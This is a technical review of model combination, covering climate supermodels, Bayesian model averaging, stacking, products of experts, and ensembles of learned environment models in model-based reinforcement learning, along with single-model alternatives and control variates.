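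The third test used two models whose parameters all lay on the same side of the true values. Their climates were 1.37 and 3.20 °C too warm. The synch rule can produce negative weights, and it gave 2.00 and −1.00 for vorticity, the local rotation of the air, the same weights as in the example with factors 1.1 and 1.05. For temperature it gave 1.30 and −0.30. The resulting supermodel ran stably and had a smaller error than either model, but it was still 0.64 °C too warm. Schevenhoven and colleagues attribute the remaining error to variables they had not combined, such as humidity, and to parameters with nonlinear effects.

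The evidence from real observations comes mainly from rainfall in the tropical Pacific, where many climate models produce a false second band of rain south of the equator. The 2023 review by Schevenhoven and colleagues describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which two atmosphere models drove a single ocean model. The ocean model received a weighted mean of their effects on its surface, with trained weights. Both atmosphere models produced the false rain band when run alone, but it was much weaker in this combined "supermodel". No weighted average of the two separate simulations could match this improvement.

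The review also reports a trial with three full-scale climate models, from Norway, the United States and Germany, which differ in structure as well as in parameters. Once a month, a procedure averaged their sea surface temperatures with trained weights and adjusted each model's ocean towards the result. The false rain band appeared in all three models and in the average of their separate runs. The supermodel suppressed it between 2006 and 2021, after the training period, although the northern band was still too wide and intense. The monthly links between the oceans were too weak to synchronize the models over most of the globe, so the averaged temperatures varied too little from month to month.

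These are tests of average climate, and nobody has yet shown that supermodels improve forecasts of real weather the way they improved forecasts in SPEEDO. In those experiments, the truth was a version of the same model, the ocean and land components were perfect, and the observations were complete and noise-free. In later work, Schevenhoven (2021) reports that supermodels trained on sparse and noisy observations still beat both the individual models and the usual average, again within SPEEDO. The review warns that training for short-term accuracy does not always improve long-term behaviour. None of these experiments involved an agent choosing actions, so they provide no evidence on model exploitation.

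Weights alone can also correct only some errors. Two models that differ in several parameters define a line, and weights that add up to one can reach only the points on that line. *Climate Model Tuning with Adaptive Supermodeling* (Seneca, Bintanja and Selten, 2025) shows that if the true parameters lie elsewhere, the best weight gives the nearest point on the line. Seneca and colleagues therefore train the weights and the internal parameters of one member together. In a simplified atmosphere model, on a case designed so that neither kind of training would be enough alone, the resulting combined model performed about as well as a perfect model. The true system again belonged to the same family as the members.

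### Learning the weights from data

Outside climate science, two standard ways to learn weights are Bayesian model averaging and stacking. They give similar-looking weighted averages but answer different questions.

*Bayesian model averaging* weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. After each observation, a model's weight is multiplied by the probability the model assigned to that observation, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the next state is 1.0 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. One model predicts 1.05 and the other 0.85, and both assume the correct noise level. After 50 observations, the odds in favour of the first model exceed 1,000 to 1 in more than 99% of cases. The average then almost equals the first model's prediction, which is off by 0.05, although weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would have given exactly 1.0.

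Minka (2000) explains in *Bayesian Model Averaging Is Not Model Combination* that Bayesian model averaging assumes one of the models generated all the data. Its weights express uncertainty about which one, and this uncertainty disappears as data accumulate, even if every model is wrong. That is the right result if one of the models is correct, but otherwise the method discards models whose errors could have offset those of the model it keeps.

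*Stacking* chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate on data not used to train the models. In this example, when accuracy is measured by squared error, the weights are close to 0.75 and 0.25 and stay there however much data arrives. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, extend the method from single predictions to probability distributions. They choose the weights that give the held-out data the highest probability under the mixture, and they recommend this method over Bayesian model averaging when none of the models is true.

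Stacking usually requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so with factors of 1.1 and 1.05 it would select the second model. The weights also depend on the held-out data, so weights fitted to a trotting robot may be wrong when it gallops.

### Multiplying models instead of averaging them

Averaging the models' probabilities keeps every outcome to which any one model gives a high probability. A *product of experts* multiplies the models' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results, which favours outcomes to which no model gives a low probability. Suppose that an object can go left, straight on or right. One model nearly rules out left, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, and the other nearly rules out right, with 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The average gives straight on a probability of 0.49, while the product gives it 0.92 because left and right each have a low probability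 under one of the models.

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds an environment model in this way. A large language model writes many short programs, each of which describes one regularity, such as how a particular object moves or what happens when it touches another. The combined model multiplies the programs' predictions, each raised to the power of a learned weight:

p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^w₁ × p₂(next state)^w₂ × …

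The weights are chosen to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. They do not have to add up to one, so agreement among programs can make the combined prediction more certain than any single program's prediction. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on the video games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They report that it learned usable models from a few observations and that a planner could use these models on unseen levels.

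Each of these programs covers part of the game, so the results provide little evidence about multiplying several complete models that contradict each other. A single overconfident model can also distort the product. If one model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, their average is 0.45 but their product, after rescaling, is below 0.01. A learned weight can reduce the influence of a model that often makes this mistake, but only if the mistake appears in the training data.

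## Do agents trained on several learned models do better than agents trained on one?

In 2018 and 2019, four papers made ensembles a standard part of model-based reinforcement learning. All four report that an agent with several environment models needs far less real experience than a *model-free* agent, which learns from real trials without predicting states. An agent with a single model might need just as little, so this comparison doesn't show that several models are better than one. *Ablations*, experiments that change or remove one part of an agent and keep the rest, provide more useful evidence.

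### Four agents with ensembles

PETS, the planner by Chua and colleagues, uses five networks. Each predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and trains on its own sample of the recordings, drawn with replacement. The planner runs each candidate action sequence through the ensemble 20 times, then generates new sequences close to the best ones. It repeats this a few times before it acts.

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and Half Cheetah. After fewer than 100 trials on each task, PETS performed about as well as the model-free method PPO did after far more training. On Half Cheetah, it needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another model-free method, and 1/125 as much as PPO. The paper's learning curves plot the highest reward reached so far, so they wouldn't show any later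 drop in performance.

Kurutach and colleagues train a policy on data generated by learned models instead of planning afresh at each step. In their agent, ME-TRPO, a randomly chosen model predicts each simulated step. After every five policy updates, the agent estimates the policy's return in each model. It continues training while the policy is improving in more than 70% of the models, with some tolerance for brief failures. Otherwise it stops, collects more real data (3,000 steps on most tasks) and retrains the models. On six simulated robots, with episodes of 100 or 200 steps, ME-TRPO matched model-free methods with about a hundredth of the data.

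A policy that has to work in every model can become too cautious. Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, therefore trained a policy that can adapt quickly to any one of five models. Let J_k(θ) be the return that model k predicts for a policy with parameters θ. Their agent, MB-MPO, chooses θ to maximise the average over the models of

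J_k(θ + α∇J_k(θ)).

The expression in brackets is the policy after one small training step of size α in model k. If α = 0, the policy does not adapt and only has to do well on average, much as in ME-TRPO. On six tasks with 200-step episodes, MB-MPO learned faster than ME-TRPO and reached higher returns on the complex tasks. It needed 10 to 100 times less data than model-free methods.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the last of the four agents, MBPO, which combines seven probabilistic networks with SAC. ME-TRPO starts its imagined episodes at the beginning of the task, so a long task requires long rollouts. MBPO starts from states the robot has already visited and predicts only a few steps ahead, using a randomly chosen network for each step. It makes 400 of these rollouts for every real step, and SAC trains the policy on the results. On Ant, a four-legged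 robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. The tasks ran for their full length of 1,000 steps, and PETS had trouble with the harder ones, including Ant.

### How many models are enough?

Kurutach and colleagues compared ME-TRPO with 1, 5, 10 and 20 models. They report that performance kept improving as they added models, most noticeably on Half Cheetah and Ant, whose motion is harder to model. They show this only in learning curves and don't state the size of each gain. Clavera and colleagues varied the number of models in MB-MPO on Half Cheetah and also found that more models helped, but with diminishing returns. Chua and colleagues say only that five models were enough for all their experiments. Janner and colleagues did not vary the number.

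The earlier formula for the variance of a mean predicts such diminishing returns. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, a planner choosing among equally worthless actions has an expected overestimate proportional to the square root of that variance. Averaging M models therefore reduces the expected overestimate to √(r + (1 − r)/M) times that of a single model.

| Members | Overestimate left, r = 0 | Overestimate left, r = 0.5 |
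|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% |
| 20 | 22% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 71% |

When the members' errors are correlated, adding more than five members helps little. ME-TRPO kept improving up to 20 models, which might mean that its models' errors were only weakly correlated. But the number of models also affects its stopping rule. With one model, the agent checks the policy in the same model that the policy has learned to exploit, while with 20 it can measure much more finely how widely an improvement holds across models. The experiment changed the number of models used for training and for this check together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

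Larger ensembles also take more computation to train. ME-TRPO took about 29 hours on Half Cheetah and 110 hours on Ant with a single graphics processor, and Kurutach and colleagues report that training the models took most of that time. Several processors could train the members in parallel, which would shorten training without reducing the total computation.

### What else contributed to the gains?

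The four agents differ from earlier ones in more than the number of models. Their networks may predict a variance, they use different methods to improve the policy, and MBPO keeps its rollouts short.

Chua and colleagues separated the ensemble from the predicted variance. They ran PETS with four kinds of model, and ranked them by performance as follows:

1. an ensemble of probabilistic networks
2. a single probabilistic network
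3. an ensemble of deterministic networks, which predict only one next state
4. a single deterministic network.

The ensemble helped with both kinds of network. But one probabilistic network did better overall than five deterministic ones, so in these tests predicting a variance helped more than adding four models. The pole on the cart was an exception. A predicted variance also can't fully replace an ensemble. Chua and colleagues found that far from the training data it could take any value, from near zero to arbitrarily large, until they restricted it to the range seen in training.

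The method of training the policy also matters. Before adding an ensemble, Kurutach and colleagues compared several methods using a single model. The older approach differentiates through the model at every step of a rollout to calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the reward. This requires the model's slopes to be accurate as well as its predictions, though the model wasn't trained to get the slopes right. Over long rollouts, the calculated changes can also become extremely large or shrink to almost zero. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) uses the model only to generate experience and limits how much the policy can change in one update. With a single model, TRPO was more stable and reached much better final performance. Some of ME-TRPO's gains over the older approach therefore come from TRPO rather than the ensemble.

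How the agent combines the models also affects the result. Kurutach and colleagues found that, with five models, drawing one at random for every imagined step was the most reliable. When they used the mean or median prediction instead, the policy still learned to exploit the models, and its performance on Half Cheetah fell late in training. Using the same model for a whole imagined episode also made exploitation possible. The choice mattered less in PETS, perhaps because a planner that replans from the real state at every step has less opportunity to build on an error than a policy that trains on the same models for many updates.

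Short rollouts reduce the damage from model error however many models there are. Janner and colleagues derive a bound on how far the real return can fall below the predicted one. Let ε be the average share of probability that the model misplaces in one step, and let rewards be at most 1. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of a reward relative to one that arrives a step earlier. For full-length rollouts, the part of the bound due to model error is

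2γε/(1 − γ)².

For rollouts of k steps from real states, it is

2kε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If ε = 0.01, the first expression is 198, so it guarantees nothing. The second is 2 for one-step rollouts and 20 for ten-step rollouts.

The complete bound also has terms for changes in the policy. Taken literally, it is best at k = 0, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues justify using the model by measuring how its error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data, and when they put this measured rate into the bound, short rollouts could be worthwhile.

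In experiments on Hopper, a one-legged robot, MBPO did best when its rollouts lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from. The imagined data also mattered. MBPO updates its policy 20 to 40 times for each step in the real environment, but updating SAC, which uses no model, equally often made it learn only slightly faster.

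Janner and colleagues conclude that an ensemble combined with short rollouts is enough to prevent model exploitation. On Hopper, the policy's predicted and real returns were closely correlated. But Janner and colleagues never ran MBPO with a single model, so their results can't show whether short rollouts alone would have been enough.

An ensemble can also improve the data that the agent collects, a benefit that doesn't depend on averaging the models' predictions. In MB-MPO, each adapted policy tends to exploit the weaknesses of the model it was adapted to. When the agent tries these policies in the real environment, it collects data where the models are wrong. Compared with collecting data using the shared policy, this improved performance by 12% on Half Cheetah and 11% on a two-legged walker.

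These ablations mostly concern errors that differ between members. Clavera and colleagues came closest to testing a shared error when they corrupted five models of Half Cheetah. They added noise to every prediction, with an average offset between zero and a chosen maximum, so the offsets were never negative and couldn't cancel. With a maximum of 0.5 or 1.0, ME-TRPO failed to learn, while MB-MPO still learned to run forwards. The test was milder than a real systematic error in one respect, because each model got a new offset in every round of training.

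### A second benchmark

All four papers tested their agents on similar robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested whether MBPO's advantage carries over from the benchmark suite OpenAI Gym to the DeepMind Control Suite, which also uses MuJoCo and has similar tasks. Their version of MBPO has seven models and one-step rollouts. In Gym, it learned as fast as the original and matched or beat SAC on all six tasks. In the Control Suite, it did worse than SAC on most of the 15 tasks, and on six of the 15 it never did better than a random policy.

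MBPO without its imagined data is SAC, so the imagined data must have caused the failure. On one of the tasks, keeping a simulated humanoid standing, even a small share of imagined data severely reduced the return. ALM, an agent that trains its policy in a latent model, failed on the same six tasks but did well without imagined data, so the problem is not specific to MBPO's ensemble.

In Gym, the models' typical error was well below 25% of the size of the quantities they predicted. It was above 25% on the six failed tasks, and above 100% on the hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured these errors on the models' training data, so the errors can't come only from the policy reaching unfamiliar states, the problem an ensemble is supposed to reduce.

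They also tried 93 combinations of settings on one hopper task, varying the size of the networks, how often they were retrained and whether the predictions came from the best one, three or five models. None worked consistently. The highest return in any run was 93, and that policy soon collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same amount of experience.

They then replaced the learned models with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. MBPO now learned something on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. No combination of learned models can be more accurate than the simulator, so better predictions alone would not have made this version of MBPO consistently learn faster than SAC on those four tasks.

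Barkley and Fridovich-Keil initially concluded that the gap was fundamental. Their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), closed most of it with two small changes. They traced one cause on the humanoid task to how the models learn to predict rewards. Each network predicts both the reward and the change in state, and training minimises their combined error. Because these quantities had very different scales, the reward had too little influence on training, and the models predicted rewards close to zero even when the real ones were much higher. MBPO learns mostly from imagined data, so its estimates of future reward also became far too low. Rescaling every predicted quantity to a similar range corrected the predicted rewards and improved the policy, though it still did worse than SAC.

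The other cause was the common practice of predicting the change in state instead of the next state. On the humanoid task, this made the networks predict much larger variances, although the simulation is deterministic. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil explain that a network trained on sparse or conflicting data can model a deterministic environment as random. When the networks predicted the next state directly, the variances fell sharply. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the follow-up lists as earlier failures, and it still performed well in Gym.

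The detailed diagnosis is based on one task and a few training runs, but the results on the other tasks support it. The two exceptions were both hopper tasks. In the earlier experiment, MBPO had also performed worse than SAC on hopper, even when MBPO used a perfect model, so the remaining problem there is probably not caused by model error.

All seven networks shared the reward error because they minimised the same badly scaled loss, so adding more networks would not have removed it. Two later variants of MBPO that use the models' uncertainty to restrict the imagined data also failed until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil made the same two changes. These results do not show that ensembles are useless in the Control Suite, but a flaw in the training method can matter far more than the number of models, and good results on one benchmark can hide it for years. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated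 that running just the first comparison on the six failed tasks with the original MBPO code would have taken over 100 days on one graphics processor.

### What current agents use

Later work has continued to use MBPO's design. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) called it state of the art and used it to test a method that adjusts an agent's settings during training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) kept MBPO's short rollouts from real states but varied their length according to where the model is reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the method and notes that imagined data often outnumbers real data by 5 to 20 times once the model is good enough.

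The two best-known lines of world-model agents, Dreamer and TD-MPC, do not depend on ensembles of environment models. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined data from a single latent model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite its state-of-the-art data efficiency in the Control Suite as evidence that imagined data can work well there. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, also has a single latent model. Its ensemble of five networks estimates the long-term value of actions rather than predicting future states.

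DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 perform well with one learned model each, so an ensemble of environment models isn't necessary for good performance. But comparing them with MBPO, which uses an ensemble, doesn't show whether an ensemble would help, because the agents also differ in what their models predict and how those models are trained and used. A fair test would be to train the same agent with one latent model and with several, giving the single model as much computing power as the whole ensemble.

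## Could a single model do the same job?

An ensemble takes more computation than a single model, so a fair comparison should include other ways to use that extra computation. Researchers have tried at least three alternatives: smoothing the function that an agent learns from one model's predictions, training one larger model, and correcting one biased model with real data. The first two can each match an ensemble in some settings, but only real data can remove an error that all the ensemble's members share.

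### A smoother value function

In MBPO, the model's errors affect the policy mainly through the *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each state. SAC learns this function largely from imagined data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, argue that an ensemble helps by making the value function smoother, not by predicting states more accurately.

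In one study, researchers trained MBPO on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with many joints, using one deterministic network, one probabilistic network, seven deterministic networks or seven probabilistic ones. Over eight runs of each, the agent with seven probabilistic networks performed much better than the others, even though the mean squared prediction error of its networks was similar to that of the single deterministic network. The difference lay in the value function, which varied less steeply from state to state with the probabilistic ensemble and had much smaller errors caused by the model's mistakes.

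Steepness determines how much harm a small prediction error does. Suppose the model puts the robot's torso 0.01 radians away from its true angle. If the estimated value changes by at most 100 per radian, this mistake shifts the value by at most 1. If the value can change by 10,000 per radian, the same mistake can shift it by 100. The steepest rate of change of a function is its *Lipschitz constant*, L. For a predicted state ŝ and the true next state s,

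|V(ŝ) − V(s)| ≤ L × (distance between ŝ and s).

A *local* Lipschitz constant depends only on the slopes near the states in the data, which is enough if the prediction errors are always small.

Zheng and colleagues extend this idea to the values that an agent has learned after many rounds of updates. With unlimited data and rounds, their theorem bounds the average distance from the best possible values by

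2γC/(1 − γ)² × (δ + 4ε²L²).

Here ε is the lowest average prediction error that a model of the chosen type can reach, δ is the largest error made in fitting the value function, and γ is the discount factor. C grows as the states in the data differ more from those that other policies would visit. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, a known reward function, bounded states and rewards, independent samples from a fixed source, and models of limited complexity.

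The bound gives little indication of the size of real errors, since for γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 19,800 even before multiplying by C. The proof also treats a limit on the average prediction error as if it held for nearly every prediction. The theorem is more useful for describing a trade-off. Forcing L down reduces the damage from model error but leaves fewer functions to choose from, so δ rises. When Zheng and colleagues raised the limit on L from 100 to 1,000 on a pendulum-balancing task, the fitting error fell sharply, while the error caused by the model grew. The agent did best with limits between 1,000 and 4,000.

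An ensemble smooths the value function because MBPO draws each imagined step from a randomly chosen network. Over many steps, the value function learns from an average over possible next states, and this averaging flattens sharp peaks. These states are most spread out where the networks disagree or predict a large variance.

If ensembles help by smoothing the value function, a single deterministic network should do as well when the agent smooths that function another way. Zheng and colleagues tried two methods. *Spectral normalisation* limits L everywhere by capping how much each layer of the value network can stretch its input. *Robust regularisation* limits L only near the training data, by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each state in the data, a quick search changes each coordinate by at most 0.1 to find a state with a very different value, and the penalty grows with the difference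 in value.

The single network with robust regularisation matched or beat the probabilistic ensemble on all five tasks: Half Cheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% as many real steps. Spectral normalisation worked well on Half Cheetah and Hopper but added little on the other three, where a cap tight enough to control the model's errors made the value function too rigid. Zheng and colleagues tuned the strength of the smoothing separately for each task, which may have favoured their methods somewhat.

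They also added the same smoothing to SAC without any environment model. It helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from limiting the effect of model error. Another result supports their explanation less well. When they replaced the search for a bad nearby state with a random shift, the agent did only slightly better on Walker than one with no smoothing. An ensemble's variation is also random, so randomness alone can't explain its success. Its members may differ most where their predictions are least reliable, which would concentrate the smoothing there.

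These results weaken the common argument that a higher return is evidence that an ensemble's members corrected each other's errors, because an agent can do much better with an ensemble even when the predictions it learns from are no more accurate. But the experiment doesn't show that averaging fails to improve predictions, because MBPO never averages its members' predicted states, and the gain in the ambiguity decomposition applies only to the mean prediction.

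Smoothing also limits the effect of an error without removing the error itself. If a model predicts rewards close to zero everywhere, as MBPO's networks did on the Control Suite's humanoid task, the value function can be smooth and still far too low. These experiments also used only single-step imagined rollouts, so they don't show whether smoothing would be enough when errors compound over several steps.

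With a single deterministic network, there are no other models' predictions to compare. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that using such a network rules out many existing ways to estimate uncertainty, and they leave a replacement to future work.

### One larger model

The compute needed to train seven networks could train one bigger network instead. Whether the two approaches give the same result depends partly on whether the networks have more adjustable parameters than there are data points.

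Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analyse this question with *random feature models*, a simplified kind of neural network. A hidden layer with random, fixed weights turns each input x into D numbers, called features. Training only chooses how to weight them:

prediction = (θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ_Dφ_D(x)) / √D.

If the number of random features, D, is larger than the number of data points, N, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The members of an ensemble have different random features but the same data. They all fit that data exactly, so their predictions can differ only at other inputs.

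The main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of one model with infinitely many features. Averaging removes the deviations caused by each member's particular features, and a wide enough single model has no such deviations. The ensemble therefore has the same systematic error as the large model.

A small example shows that the equality can be approximate under the mild conditions for which Dern and colleagues present it as exact. Suppose there is one data point, with a target of 1. Each feature is equally likely to be 1 at both the data point and a new point, or 2 at the data point and 4 at the new point. The infinitely wide model predicts 1.8 at the new point. Models with two features predict 1, 1.8 or 2, and their average is 1.65. With 100 features per model, the average is 1.798, so the difference hardly matters for wide models. The equality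 is exact if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, as much earlier work assumed. When Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 models in a numerical test, the result looked the same as the infinitely wide model.

A similar result holds for models of realistic size. The variance caused by the random features is roughly proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of features in a model. Averaging M models divides this variance by M, and giving one model M times as many features reduces it by about the same factor. An ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features should therefore be about equally accurate. Dern and colleagues found this for random feature models and, using data on California house prices, for ordinary neural networks. They also prove that, with a penalty on large weights, the difference between an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model is at most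 proportional to the strength of the penalty.

The theorem also changes how to interpret the variance among the members' predictions. If the average member equals the infinitely wide model, the variance is the expected squared change in a member's prediction when that member is made infinitely wide. It therefore measures the effect of added capacity, which need not match the uncertainty due to limited data. The two are proportional with Gaussian features, but Dern and colleagues found that they could differ substantially from one input to another with ReLU features, which are common in neural networks.

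The equivalence does not hold for models with fewer features than data points. Such a model can't fit all the data, and its errors depend on which features it has. Averaging many of them gives predictions like those of ridge regression, which reduces overfitting by penalising large weights. The number of features per member sets the strength of this implicit penalty, so adding members has a different effect from widening one model. In the experiments on house prices, large ensembles differed substantially from a large single model when the members had fewer parameters than data points. The difference shrank once members had more parameters than data points, though less sharply for neural networks than for random feature models.

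An environment model can have more weights than recorded values to predict, or fewer, depending on how much data the agent has collected. In the agents that Zheng and colleagues trained on the smaller robots, each network had four hidden layers of 200 units, with 120,000 weights between those layers alone. After a few thousand real steps, the weights outnumber the recorded values. After 200,000 steps, with more than ten values per step, there are over two million recorded values. The theory may therefore describe an agent's models better early in training than later.

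Earlier experiments with image classifiers had suggested that one larger network could replace an ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four copies of a standard network with a single wider network. The two were equally accurate by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, both on images like the training data and on a newly collected test set. They also improved on mostly the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on the ordinary test images and 0.76 on the new ones.

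Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles are especially robust when the data changes. For single networks, accuracy on familiar images largely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed the same relationship, so they did better on unfamiliar images only to the extent that they did better on familiar ones. Dern and colleagues cite later experiments by Theisen and colleagues (2024) as further evidence that deep ensembles have few benefits over larger single models.

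Language models provide evidence in the other direction. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how best to train a model when data is fixed but computation is unlimited. They trained models on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out text. Without careful tuning, larger models eventually began to overfit. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, up to 30 times the standard setting, the loss kept falling as the models grew. They fitted a curve to these results to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model, and fitted another to estimate the loss of an ensemble with infinitely many members.

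| Method | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|
| One model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited members of 300 million parameters, settings tuned for a single model | 3.34 |
| Unlimited members of 300 million parameters, settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 |

These limits are extrapolated from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of usually up to five members. When Kim and colleagues repeated the single-model estimate with different random seeds, it varied by at most 0.02, much less than the gap between 3.43 and 3.27. The ensembles' advantage doesn't depend entirely on extrapolation, because an actual ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. But model size still mattered. Even an ensemble with unlimited members, each with 150 million parameters,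 would have a higher loss than the single-model limit.

The ensemble also did best with more passes through the data and a weaker penalty than were best for a single model, which made each member overfit more. An experiment that builds an ensemble using the best settings for a single model may therefore underestimate how well an ensemble can perform.

Kim and colleagues' results don't contradict the theorem about random features. The theorem covers models whose features stay fixed during training and that have little or no penalty on large weights. Kim and colleagues used strong penalties, and their language models learned their own features. Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which the data contains several useful patterns, but each network tends to learn only one. Separately trained networks learn different patterns, and their combination can use them all. If this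 is right, a larger network won't necessarily learn what several smaller ones would.

An agent with little real experience and plenty of computing power faces a problem similar to the one Kim and colleagues studied, but they tested language models on text like the training data, without rollouts or a planner that could exploit the models' errors. Their results are a reason to compare ensembles directly with larger environment models, using equal compute and separately tuned settings, rather than to assume that either will perform better.

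### One biased simulator corrected with real data

A larger model trained in the same way would probably repeat an error that all of an ensemble's members share. Real measurements can reveal such an error because they don't depend on the models' assumptions. *Control variates*, a standard statistical method, can combine a few real measurements with many simulated ones without taking on the simulator's bias.

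Suppose an engineer wants to know a robot's average speed over many possible starting positions but can run only 20 real trials, which average 1.10. A simulator started from the same 20 positions averages 1.45, so it overestimates the speed. Its average over a million starting positions is 1.40, which suggests that the 20 positions were slightly favourable and raised the average by 0.05. Subtracting this from the real average gives a corrected estimate of 1.05. If the simulator overestimated every speed by a further 1.0, its averages would be 2.45 and 2.40, and the correction would still be 0.05.

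In general, let X be the real result of a trial and Y the simulated result from the same starting position. The corrected result is

X − λ(Y − average of Y over all starting positions).

The term in brackets averages zero, so the correction introduces no bias for any fixed λ. If λ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which reduces variance as much as running about five times as many real trials, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. The correction works even if the simulator is wrong on average, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones.

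Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use this method to train a value function. The usual training loss is the squared *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the estimated value of an action and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Their loss is

real error on real data − λ × (simulated error on the real states and actions − simulated error on a large simulated data set).

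The first simulated error is calculated by resetting the simulator to each state the real robot visited and repeating the same action. The second is calculated by reweighting the simulated data so that each state and action counts as often as it would in real experience.

They prove that, however wrong the simulator is, the expected gradient of this loss is the same as with real data alone, and that with the best λ the gradient's variance is no higher. A poor simulator therefore makes the method less useful but doesn't bias the gradient. Even a perfect simulator can't remove the variance that comes from chance in the real outcomes, because the simulated outcomes are drawn independently. The proof assumes the correct weights are known. In practice, Hemo and colleagues estimate them with a classifier and prevent the loss from becoming negative, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

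In their first experiment, they estimated action values for Humanoid with a simulator whose gravity differed in strength and direction from the "real" environment. Control variates gave smaller errors than real data alone at every amount of data. Simply mixing real and simulated data worked best when real data was scarcest. Beyond about 2,000 real samples, control variates did better, because the simulator's bias kept the mixture's error from falling further.

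Policies improved too, mainly when the simulator was poor. Hemo and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then fine-tuned them with both kinds of data. On Ant, their method did about as well as the alternatives when the simulator was slightly or moderately wrong, and clearly better when it was very wrong. On Walker, it tied for best in the hardest case with a method that discards misleading simulated transitions. The estimated λ fell as the simulator got worse, from 0.37 to 0.08 on Ant and from 0.45 to 0.25 on Walker, so the agent automatically relied less on bad simulations.

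Further tests of learning from fixed data sets used far more simulated than real data. On Hopper and on a task in which a robot arm hits a puck towards a target, control variates did better than real data alone or a simple mixture of real and simulated data.

In all these experiments, the "real" environment was another MuJoCo simulation with different physical settings. A physical robot could differ from its simulator in ways that changing the settings can't reproduce. The method also requires resetting the simulator to the robot's exact state, which isn't possible if sensors measure only part of that state.

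Control variates correct an average over the states and actions in the real data, so they can't show how the robot would gallop if it has only trotted. They correct the value estimate but not the model, so the model's rollouts stay as biased as before. If a learned environment model replaces the simulator, the correction also needs real data that the model wasn't trained on. A model usually overfits its training data, so its errors there would make the bias look smaller than it is.

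Control variates and ensembles can be used together. Hemo and colleagues suggest extending their approach to model-based reinforcement learning with several biased simulators, but they haven't tested this.

### What the alternatives cost

The resources an ensemble needs depend on whether the agent averages its models or uses one at a time. The table compares an ensemble of M networks with the alternatives that use only learned models.

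| Method | Networks to train | Networks to store afterwards | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, averaged | M | M | M evaluations |
| Ensemble, random member at each step | M | M | 1 evaluation |
| One network with as many weights in total | 1 large | 1 large | about the same as M small evaluations |
| One small network with a smoother value function | 1 | 1 | 1 evaluation |
| Ensemble distilled into one small network | M + 1 | 1 | 1 evaluation |

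Total training time rises more slowly than the number of models, because the agent also has to train its policy and value function. For 200,000 real steps on Walker, Zheng and colleagues needed 29.6 hours with one deterministic network and 60.0 hours with seven probabilistic ones. The two smoothing methods, robust regularisation and spectral normalisation, took 45.4 and 54.2 hours. The times on Ant were similar, at 34.0, 62.3, 48.3 and 57.1 hours in the same order. Smoothing therefore saved at most about a quarter of the ensemble's time, even though it used one network instead of seven.

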